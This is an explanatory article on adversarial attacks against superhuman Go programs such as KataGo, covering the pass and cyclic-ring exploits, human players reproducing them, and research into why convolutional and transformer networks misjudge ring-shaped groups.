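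KataGo doesn't predict these losses. In 247 of the 250 games that Wang and colleagues studied, it passed and lost. After its last move in each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86. The adversary's own small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to predict them.

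Some Go players objected that the attack exploits a technicality of scoring. They argued that KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to play as humans do, and that it would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off all the options that make KataGo play in a more human way. The network also receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any other set. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details such as ko and self-capture.

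The reply shows that passing was a real mistake, but the objection still limits what we can learn from it. KataGo correctly treated the scattered stones as dead, but it passed when it still had to capture them before the game ended. That is a mistake about scoring and timing, so the pass attack provides little evidence about whether the network can tell when a group is safe.

The attack also exploited a fairly shallow weakness. A crude script that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible won 45% of its games as White against Latest playing without search, usually because of komi. The network from a quarter of the way through training, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played entirely random moves. Searching with only four visits per move made both networks hard to beat this way.

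Search also defeats the trained pass adversary. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, that the adversary won more than half of its games when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman. They later repeated the tests with settings closer to normal match play. The adversary, using the recursive search, then won 88% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it couldn't exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

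Wang and colleagues then wrote a defence into KataGo's code. It forbids passing while KataGo has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, so KataGo keeps playing until its territory is beyond dispute. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version. The defence hardly affects KataGo's ordinary strength. Without search, the defended network won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one, and at 2,048 visits it won 461 of 1,000.

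However, the rule creates a new weakness. In a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who may not pass can be forced to move first. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. This adversary beat the defended KataGo by repeatedly setting up sekis, but lost to the undefended one. Any later adversary trained against the defended version might have been exploiting the rule, so they also had to test it against the original KataGo.

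### The cyclic adversary

With passing ruled out, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack from the beginning, using a 28-stage curriculum. The adversary first played a 6-block KataGo network without search, then stronger networks up to Latest, and then Latest with search increasing from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. This produced the cyclic adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

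| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Undefended KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The undefended KataGo lost at least as often as the defended one, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch. The adversary also doesn't win by ending games early. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website with the game records, shows ten sample games against the defended version at 4,096 visits. The adversary usually won by more than 100 points, but it lost two of the games, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Its strategy gives up most of the board to make the capture possible, so it loses by a wide margin when the capture fails.

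None of the simple scripts had much success against the defended KataGo, even when it played without search, though Mirror Go won very occasionally. Finding this weakness, unlike the one in passing, required a trained opponent.

The same adversary plays like a beginner against people. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since their adversaries do badly even against KataGo networks they weren't trained against.

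Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, more than 100 times as much as the pass adversary. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it is about 10% of the later estimate of 21,681 GPU-days. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. Most of the computation went into the later stages of the curriculum, where the victim searched thousands of positions before every move.

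A weaker attack would have needed much less compute. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary was winning 64.6% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it was winning 94%. An attacker who only wanted to beat KataGo at that setting could have stopped there. The remaining 1,000 or so GPU-days raised the win rate by less than two percentage points, although they also trained the adversary against victims with far more search.

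Published win rates rose as training continued. In January 2023, Wang and colleagues reported winning more than 77% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and a stronger adversary later won 97.3%. Each figure is a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is at the setting tested, since a better attack might win more often.

### How the strategy changed during training

The adversary began attacking rings only later in training. To trace how its strategy developed, an expert player on the team reviewed five randomly chosen games against each of four victims, at regular intervals until training ended at 545 million steps. Every win against a defended victim came through an important capture that the victim had misjudged.

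Early on, the adversary regularly beat only the weakest KataGo network. The expert found no consistent plan in these games. The network, playing without search, misjudged the liberties of many different groups, often just before losing them.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating Latest without search and had developed a recognisable strategy. It let KataGo build a very large group with few liberties, then surrounded it with kos and with single stones in atari. KataGo often made the decisive mistake by filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected. This left the whole group in atari, and the adversary captured it on the next move. A minority of these groups were rings.

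This stage shows that KataGo's errors about large groups don't always depend on a ring. KataGo's input already marks the stones of any group with two liberties, so the network didn't have to count liberties in the position before its mistake, but it did have to work out how its own move would change the count. In the expert's example, KataGo could have kept its main group by giving up some stones at the bottom of the board. A player who understood the danger would have done so, while a rule that favours keeping stones connected would produce KataGo's mistake.

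A little search would have revealed the threat, since the capture was usually only one move away. At this stage the adversary won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so these are errors the network makes without search, not errors KataGo makes as people normally use it.

While the adversary improved against strong networks, it got worse against the weak 6-block network. The expert didn't think this network understood the trap. It tended to make defensive moves even when it was far ahead and could have gained more elsewhere, and it often captured the stones in atari around its large group. Some of these moves happened to save the group. Human beginners do something similar when they can't tell whether a group needs defending, so a network can resist an attack without evaluating the position correctly.

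From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. It soon did very well against strong networks without search, but struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. According to the expert, this was because the captures were still too quick. Attacks that worked at 4,096 visits generally left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture, and many of the earlier attacks left fewer. Towards the end of training, the adversary began to build rings that took longer to capture, and it started to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits.

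## How the cyclic attack works and why amateurs can refute it

Wang and colleagues closely analysed one game in which the cyclic adversary beat KataGo. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, and had the defence against passing too early. The adversary played White and won by capturing a ring of Black stones. The team's expert player judged that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have saved the ring.

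### One game from start to finish

The adversary played poor moves from the beginning. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was already above 90%, and the expert agreed that Black had a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. A strong player would call this group dead, but the adversary builds one like it in game after game. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and leaves the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects this helps the attack later. Because KataGo is strong in the centre, it tends not to answer white moves there directly, which gives the adversary time to prepare.

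From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones to surround Black's stones in the top left, which took more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, it led KataGo to form an isolated group that connected back to itself in a loop.

KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance to save the ring at move 189. A straightforward move would have rescued the ring and kept a huge lead, but KataGo played somewhere else. The game went on for another 109 moves, and KataGo never had a way to make up for losing the ring.

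### How to save a ring

The position below shows the end of such an attack in miniature. Black's ring surrounds four white stones, and other white stones surround the ring.

```
    A B C D E F G H
 7  . . . . . . . .
 6  O O O O O O O .
 5  X X X X X X X O
 4  X O O O O . X O
 3  X X X X X X X O
 2  O O O O O O O .
 1  . . . . . . . .
```

The ring and the four stones inside it each have only one liberty, F4. If it is Black's turn, Black plays F4 and captures the four stones. The ring then encloses four empty points in a row, which is enough for two eyes even if White moves next. If White plays C4 or D4, Black plays the other. If it is White's turn, White plays F4 and captures all 16 black stones.

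The ring and its interior cover 21 points. Under area scoring, they all go to Black in one case and to White in the other, so a single move changes the final margin by 42 points. For a ring that covers a third of a full board, the change is about 240 points, so the adversary can give up most of the board and still win easily.

In a real game, both groups usually have more liberties and the players race to fill them. Black can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it before White captures the ring. Like any other surrounded group, the ring can also survive by making two eyes or escaping. A beginner who checks whether a large group has two eyes or a way out doesn't need to notice that it forms a ring.

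KataGo sometimes saves its rings, but the reason isn't always clear. The expert also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In six, the adversary never had a clear opportunity to capture the ring, because KataGo broke through the white stones around it or connected it to another group. KataGo's search may have found the threat. However, most of the saving moves were also typical of a player who is far ahead and wants to finish the game safely, so the ring may have survived by luck.

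### KataGo's estimates during the attack

In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured this over many games by calculating the error of KataGo's estimates at 4,096 visits. The error at each turn is −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave the eventual winner. An estimate of 50% has an error of 0.69, while 99% confidence in the eventual loser has an error of 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, the average error stayed well above the level for ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. It presumably dropped that early because many games continue long after the capture, as the analysed game did after move 189.

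Only part of this error is a misjudgment of the position. Before move 189, Black was winning, since one good move would have kept the ring and the lead. An estimate of 99% was correct for a competent player and wrong only because KataGo went on to miss that move. After move 189, Black was lost whatever it played, so a high estimate could only be a mistake about the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo does stay confident for many moves after the loss is certain. These later estimates are therefore better evidence that the network misjudges whether the ring is safe.

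Some games don't follow the usual pattern of a long plateau and a sudden drop. In one that Wang and colleagues picked at random, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its small network learned to predict results against KataGo, so a high estimate before move 189 is a forecast that KataGo will blunder. The estimates therefore don't show that the network judges rings better than KataGo, and they are little evidence of who would win if both sides played well.

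### The attack needs a large board

The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and Wang and colleagues tested it on all those sizes against KataGo at 8,192 visits. It formed rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and it won only on those boards.

The attack probably fails on smaller boards because they lack space. The miniature ring above needs 8 columns and 5 rows with its surrounding stones, even though it uses the edge of the board as one of its walls. The adversary also has to keep its outer stones alive and hold enough of the remaining board to win after the capture. A lack of practice is a less plausible explanation. Boards smaller than 12 by 12 made up only 11% of the adversary's training games, but the attack worked on 12-by-12 boards and not on 9-by-9 boards, though each made up 4%.

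Small boards are also easier to search because there are fewer moves to consider, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the lack of space for a ring. It does show that when the adversary can't build a ring, it plays like a novice and has no other reliable way to win.

### People who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the novice on the team who beat the cyclic adversary, also beat the earlier pass adversary twice. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his winning margins in those games as 253.5 and 314.5 points, far larger than his margins against the cyclic adversary. The cyclic adversary is therefore the better Go player, though its public games on KGS put it at only about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks on that server run from 30 for beginners down to 1, with the stronger dan ranks above them. At 17 kyu, the adversary would win some games against beginners, but a typical club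 player would beat it comfortably.

These results don't directly show that people are better than KataGo at judging rings. The adversary plays badly from the first move, so a person can build a lead and win without forming a ring. Tony Wang also had the advantage of knowing how the adversary worked.

The claim that a beginner could have saved the ring in the analysed game rests on the expert's reading of the position. That reading is strong evidence about which moves would have worked, since an expert can play out the alternatives, but weaker evidence about what beginners would play. A simple test would be to show a group of beginners the board before move 189, without any explanation, and ask them for Black's best move.

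### People who use the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without help from a computer. One opponent was JBXKata005, a modified version of KataGo ranked 9 dan. It was the strongest program available to play on KGS at the time, and the researchers had no connection with it. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it. In the game he lost, he also made the capture, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

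Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent, human or program. General strength therefore can't explain Pelrine's nine-stone win against a professional-level program.

Wang and colleagues describe the key moments in four of Pelrine's wins:

| Opponent | Inside group or start of the ring | Ring surrounded | End of the game |
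|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

Pelrine's plan in each game is to set up a group for the program to surround, surround the program's ring of stones in turn, and make the ring's capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

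By move 95 of the game against KataGo, Pelrine had created a position in which Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. Forming the ring was therefore sound, and KataGo's mistake came later, when the ring needed defending and KataGo played elsewhere. A program that refused to form rings would avoid the attack but would also have to reject some good moves.

In the even game against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer escape at move 189, although it still had several liberties. Pelrine finished the capture by move 237. In the nine-stone game, the white stones around the ring still had numerous weaknesses at move 141. JBXKata005 could easily have made the ring safe or captured some of the key white stones, but it did neither and lost the group.

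The nine-stone game also suggests that the attack doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of stones. The handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's inside group from the start, which made the attack slightly harder to set up, but it still worked. A person couldn't have adapted the attack to such a different board if it were only a particular sequence of moves that confuses one network.

### Other Go programs

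The adversary trained only against KataGo, so KataGo's losses alone could have reflected something peculiar to its training. Wang and colleagues tested this by playing the adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. At these settings, each program won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits, a level the researchers estimate is already superhuman. They also prevented both programs from resigning.

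The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). With so few wins, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF.

A novice should win essentially no games against programs this strong, so even rates far below 97% are high. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 points below an opponent wins about one game in 1,000, and a novice is much further below ELF than that. An ordinary player who won 3.5% of games against a program rated 4,395, the estimate for ELF's later version, would be rated about 3,820, close to the 3,845 of the best human at the time. The adversary won this often while playing at 17 kyu, so its wins must come from a weakness in the programs.

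The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's moves. Leela Zero and ELF often played something else, which could spoil a plan that depended on a particular reply. Pelrine, who could adapt to the opponent, did much better. *Human games* records six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, as well as the win at 100,000 visits. Leela Zero searched less in most of these games than it did against the adversary, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the adversary's 6.1% win rate reflects its difficulty in steering an unfamiliar program into the trap more than any resistance to the trap.

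Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF, Leela Zero, Sai (a program derived from Leela Zero) and Tencent's FineArt. Wang and colleagues report these wins without giving the number of games or the settings, so their report doesn't show how often the programs lose this way. The attacker doesn't need to run the target program's network, because a person can learn the strategy from games against a public program and then use it against a private one.

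### Human robustness

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues defined a Go program as human robust if no opponent can make it lose a game through a blunder that a human would not make. This standard concerns only the kind of mistake, but they also set others based on how much computing an attacker or a defender needs.

KataGo's play at move 189 fails this standard. The adversary had created the position, the mistake lost the game, and the expert thought a person who otherwise played at KataGo's level would easily have found the right move. One such game is enough to show that a program isn't human robust, so the adversary's win rate doesn't matter here. Leela Zero fails as well. After Pelrine surrounded its ring, the program could still have saved it by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't detect the danger in time.

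A program can lose to a stronger player, or go wrong in an opening that people also find bewildering, and still be human robust. This standard is therefore more useful than a count of losses for studying what a network has learned. It sets aside errors that may only reflect how hard a position is, and leaves those that need some other explanation because people easily avoid them.

However, the definition doesn't specify which humans it means. A professional avoids many mistakes that a beginner makes, so whether a particular move fits the definition could depend on who is chosen. People also overlook captures when they are tired or short of time, so the definition is most useful if it refers to mistakes that people avoid when they have time to look at the board. For the cyclic attack, the choice of human makes little difference if the expert is right that players with a few months' experience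 might find the saving move.

Tseng and colleagues say that people understand the attack well enough to explain the defence easily to novices. They also found that people can defend about equally easily against the adversary's later variations, which change the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Someone who has learned to check whether a surrounded group can survive can use the same check against every variation.

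### Shin Jin-seo's match and Ke Jie's remarks

A person can also beat KataGo without exploiting its weakness, given a large enough head start. In July 2026, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul by two games to one. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, but some headlines made this sound like a victory on equal terms, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

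The time limits were unequal too. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, and it had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. A player could resign only when more than 30 points behind or after losing a large group.

Shin lost the first game. KataGo upset his preparation with an unexpected early move, and after a slip at move 90 he had to try to kill an isolated white group in the centre. The group survived, and KataGo later killed Shin's black stones in the lower left. KataGo's successful defence against the best human player shows how reliable it can be when the position resembles ordinary Go.

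For the second game, Shin chose Mi Yuting's flying dagger, the complicated corner opening that has troubled Go programs in the past. But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose it because it settles a large area early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points, although at one stage he thought he was going to lose. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline mentions the handicap, describes the third game as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle of the game. Shin won that one by 11.5 points.

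None of these accounts mentions a ring-shaped group, and the two games Shin won had closer scores than a cyclic attack produces. He avoided fights and protected the lead the handicap gave him, rather than giving up most of the board for one capture. 羊城晚报 values the two handicap stones at about 17 points, and 观察者网 puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5. By these figures, KataGo gained about 12 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so he would probably have lost both without the handicap.

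The result was still impressive. 观察者网, citing the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, notes that KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals two stones. But the match measured how well KataGo plays against an opponent playing good Go, so it provides no evidence about whether KataGo can recognise a ring that is in danger.

In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, reportedly said that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players. They play messy moves, the program follows along, and they gradually wear it down. He called this exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength. He also said that it works even when the program has a nine-stone handicap, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time. The fullest account of the livestream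 is second-hand, in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site.

Ke credited the discovery to researchers who used very weak programs to attack strong ones, which matches the work on the cyclic adversary. The nine-stone claim also matches Pelrine's result. However, "messy moves" describes the method misleadingly. Scripts that played random moves near the edge had no real success once KataGo could no longer lose by passing too early. Pelrine's moves looked strange because they were part of a plan that a normal opponent would have stopped.

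The account includes no games that Ke won this way, and his claim about AlphaGo is hard to check because DeepMind never released the program. AlphaGo combines a neural network with tree search, as KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF do, so a similar weakness is plausible. But the adversary had low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF. A strategy that beats one program nearly every time can therefore need considerable adaptation to beat another, and Ke would have had only three games to make it work.

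## Why the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all lose ring-shaped groups that a beginner could save, so the cause is probably something these programs share. All three use convolutional layers and learn by self-play, and researchers have suspected both. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, proposed a mechanism that depends mainly on the convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues later trained a program with a different kind of network, and it loses rings too.

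### Counting the same liberty twice

Wu explained his hypothesis in a comment on a 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It starts from the short range of convolutional layers, most of which carry information only one point further. The network therefore has to collect the liberties of a long group over dozens of layers. It also has to learn each step separately during training, because the layers don't share weights.

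Wu thinks that training would easily settle on a method that passes partial counts along the group in each direction. If a stone has one liberty of its own and a count of three arrives from the stones to its east, the network passes a count of four to the west. It also passes a separate count to the east, of the liberties found so far on the western side. This method gives the right answer for a group that branches but never loops.

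In a large ring, a liberty count passed from stone to stone in one direction eventually returns to its starting stone from the other. The count is only a number, with no record of which liberties it includes, so the network adds them again. A flood fill avoids this by marking every point it has counted. The network would need an equivalent, such as a record of where each part of a count came from. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

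Another comment in the same discussion describes two definitions of a liberty count. One is the size of the set of empty points next to the group. The other is a running sum taken from stone to stone without turning back, corrected for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The set is mathematically simpler, but the sum needs less memory, and the two rarely give different counts in ordinary games.

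Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause this problem, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such eyes are extremely common in training. Large rings are much rarer. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting those that are already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A method that fails only on large rings would work in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it.

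Wu was more than 70% confident that this is the main reason for the errors, even if some of the details are wrong.

### An example with sixteen stones

The example below illustrates the idea with an invented counting rule. Nobody has found this exact calculation inside KataGo.

```
    A B C D E F G
 7  O O O . O O O
 6  O X X X X X O
 5  O X O O O X O
 4  . X O . O X O
 3  O X O O O X O
 2  O X X X X X O
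 1  O O O O O O O
```

Black's ring has 16 stones and encloses eight white stones. The empty point in the centre, D4, doesn't touch the ring. The ring's only liberties are D7, which is next to the stone on D6, and A4, which is next to the stone on B4.

Suppose that the network keeps two counts for each stone, one moving clockwise and one anticlockwise, and that both start at zero. Number the stones clockwise and let l(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. The clockwise count R for stone i after t steps is

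R(i, t) = R(i − 1, t − 1) + l(i − 1)

The anticlockwise count follows the same rule in the other direction. The network's total for a stone is the sum of both counts and the stone's own liberties.

The corner stone on F2 has no liberties of its own. The stones on D6 and B4 are each six steps from it in one direction and ten in the other, so the total at F2 changes as follows:

| Steps | Total at F2 |
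|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 2 |
| 10 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 25 | 6 |
| 26 to 32 | 8 |

The total is correct for only four steps. After 32 steps, both counts have gone around the ring twice and included its two liberties each time, so the total is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 instead of 2.

On a straight chain of 16 stones with two liberties, the same rule gives every stone a total of 2 after 15 steps. The total then stays at 2 because no counts arrive from beyond the ends of the chain.

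Breaking the ring also corrects the total. If the stone on F6 changes from black to white, the other 15 black stones form a bent chain from E6 around to F5. The end stones touch only diagonally, so no count can pass between them. The white stones inside are still enclosed, and the black chain still has two liberties, but the total at F2 is now 2.

This example is only about counting, because the ring isn't in danger. The white stones inside have a single liberty, so Black can capture them at D4 even if White moves first.

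### The liberty counts that KataGo already receives

The input that Wu designed for KataGo already marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to compute those counts. For the ring above, the input would mark all 16 stones as having two liberties.

Double counting could therefore mislead KataGo most easily while a ring still has at least four liberties and the input doesn't mark it. This fits part of the attack, because the last chance to save a ring can come well before its capture. But KataGo often stays confident until one move before the capture. By then, the adversary has usually reduced the ring to three liberties and then to two, and the input has contained the correct count each time. A lack of information about liberties can't explain its confidence at that stage.

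One possible reason is that a liberty count doesn't settle whether a group is safe. The network has to combine the count with other evidence, which it could misjudge even when the count is right.

One possibility is that the network miscounts eyes. Suppose a ring has one eye and needs a second to live. If information about that eye reached a stone from both directions, the network might treat it as two eyes, and the liberty marks wouldn't correct the error. This extension of Wu's idea is speculative, but according to Wang and colleagues, Wu varied the eyes as well as the liberties when he wrote ring positions for KataGo's training in December 2022.

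Programs that don't use liberty counts as inputs also misjudge rings. In the forum discussion, Wu reported running three such programs modelled on AlphaZero (Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo) on test positions by hand. All three made large errors about rings, as KataGo does. KataGo's liberty inputs therefore can't be the cause of the problem, and they evidently don't prevent it either.

The post questions whether double counting is the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view. He argued that KataGo handles such liberties correctly when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, which suggests that the ring causes the failure.

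### Positions that differ by one or two stones

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions in which KataGo makes the error. In many of them, breaking the ring made the error disappear, even when the stones inside were still surrounded, as they are after the change at F6 in the example. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the enclosed stones.

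These edits are evidence against an alternative explanation from the same discussion, that KataGo wrongly treats the small living group inside the ring as dead. If the mistake came only from misjudging the inside group, it should remain when the ring is broken but the inside group is still alive and surrounded.

Wang and colleagues tested this with closely matched pairs of positions. They built the first pair by hand, with few moves available to either player. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones breaks the ring but doesn't change the score, the liberty counts, the best next moves or which groups are alive or dead. In the second pair, which comes from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring and alters the score by at most one point. In both pairs, the ring is already dead and KataGo's side is certain to lose.

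A network that judged whether groups were safe should evaluate the two versions in each pair almost identically. Wang and colleagues report that many KataGo networks, when playing without search, evaluate them "dramatically" differently, but the researchers don't give the estimates or the number of networks.

Even without figures, these pairs are better evidence than lost games. A player who loses a ring may have failed to read a long sequence of moves, but both versions in each pair require the same reading. The difference in evaluation must therefore come from a feature that doesn't affect the group's safety, as expected if the network uses a heuristic. This doesn't show that the heuristic involves counting liberties, because any rule that responds to closed loops could produce the same result.

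Rings with a gap are harder for Wu's hypothesis to explain, because in its simplest version a gap should stop the count from going around. According to the expert on Wang's team, KataGo probably treats a ring with one stone missing as complete. The ring that KataGo failed to save at move 189 of the game described earlier is an example.

The hypothesis could still be right if the network also passes counts between stones that aren't connected yet but can be whenever necessary. It would be reasonable for the network to learn this, since strong players often treat such stones as one group. An enemy stone in the gap would prevent the stones from connecting there, which would explain why Wu's edits removed the error while an empty gap may not.

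### Differences inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the misjudgment appears. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In Latest, the 40-block network they attacked, each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

Wang and colleagues gave the ring from the researcher's game to nine networks from the same training run: Latest, four earlier networks and four later ones, at roughly equal intervals. They measured how far each network's activations differed from those of Latest. The two newest networks had trained on some ring positions.

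The networks were very similar up to about layer 11. The newest one then gradually diverged, and the difference was clear from about layer 16 and much larger from layers 21 and 22. When Wang and colleagues averaged the activations within each channel, both of the newest networks separated from the others after layer 21. The networks that hadn't trained on rings stayed closer to Latest, so a similar amount of ordinary training doesn't explain the change. Wang and colleagues inferred that KataGo's misjudgment probably arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21.

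This is compatible with double counting. Each layer corresponds to a block with two short-range convolutions, so by layer 21 information can have travelled about 40 points, far enough to go around many large rings. But almost any explanation would predict a late difference, because the early layers can't cover a whole ring.

At layer 26, two channels stood out, which the researchers call M4 and K15. Their values differed between Latest and the newest network across the entire board. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared Latest's activations on the two versions of each matched pair. They tested four pairs in all:

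| Starting position | Change | State of the ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Swap two stones' colours to break the ring | Dead | Strong |
| Researcher's game against KataGo | Change one stone's colour to break the ring | Dead | Strong |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | Move one stone by one point to open the ring | Alive | Weaker |
| Derived from the previous position | Move one stone when the ring is already broken | Already broken | Nothing unusual |

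The last pair, a control, shows that the two channels don't react to every small change in the stones. This makes it more likely that closing or opening the ring caused the other differences.

These results locate an effect of the ring inside the network, but they don't show how the network makes its mistake. Wang and colleagues observed the activations without changing them. A more direct test would run Latest on a complete ring, replace the values of M4 and K15 with those from the broken ring, and check whether the evaluation changes. A change would show that the error reaches the output through these channels, but it wouldn't explain how earlier layers produce the error.

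The two channels may track who is winning rather than count liberties. The network would need a liberty count mainly at the ring's stones, but M4 and K15 change over the whole board. The sign of the difference also depends on whose turn it is, as it would if the channels represented how well the player to move is doing. Such a signal would change a lot in the first two pairs, where breaking the ring changes the evaluation. It would change less in the third, where the ring is alive and KataGo is winning in both versions, and hardly at all in the control.

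A further control could test this possibility with a pair of positions without rings, where a small change shifts the evaluation just as much for an ordinary reason, such as giving a dead group a second eye. If M4 and K15 changed just as strongly, they would be tracking the evaluation rather than the ring.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is weaker in the third pair because the group is safe with or without a complete ring. Another possible explanation is that the network treats both versions partly as rings, since the player can still close the gap. Testing living rings that an enemy stone has broken would help to separate these explanations.

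Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error may start before layer 26, since the networks already differ in earlier layers. Work on other programs hadn't settled the question either. In the forum discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy head mentioned a group that had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

### Replacing the convolutional layers

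When Wu proposed his hypothesis, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design developed for images. It divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, each patch can take in information directly from any other patch, so the network doesn't have to pass it from stone to stone.

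The transformer had the same inputs as KataGo, including the liberty marks, and the same output heads. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch through self-play, without any games by convolutional networks. They started with four layers, then moved to eight and finally 16, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it played its own. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3% of the estimated compute used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

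The resulting program was strong but needed much more search than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the human record of 3,877, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. At the higher setting, it reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it beat Yilun Yang by 12 points and lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the flying dagger opening. It then won a rematch by four points after Li agreed to avoid that opening.

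The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to its 3.5% against ELF and high for a program that plays like a novice. In eight sample games, it won four by 86.5 to 130.5 points and lost four by 261.5 to 337.5, so it either captured a huge number of stones or lost almost the whole board.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, less than it took to train the transformer. The new version won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against opponents using up to 2,048. It often builds small groups inside the ring and leaves little open space on the board.

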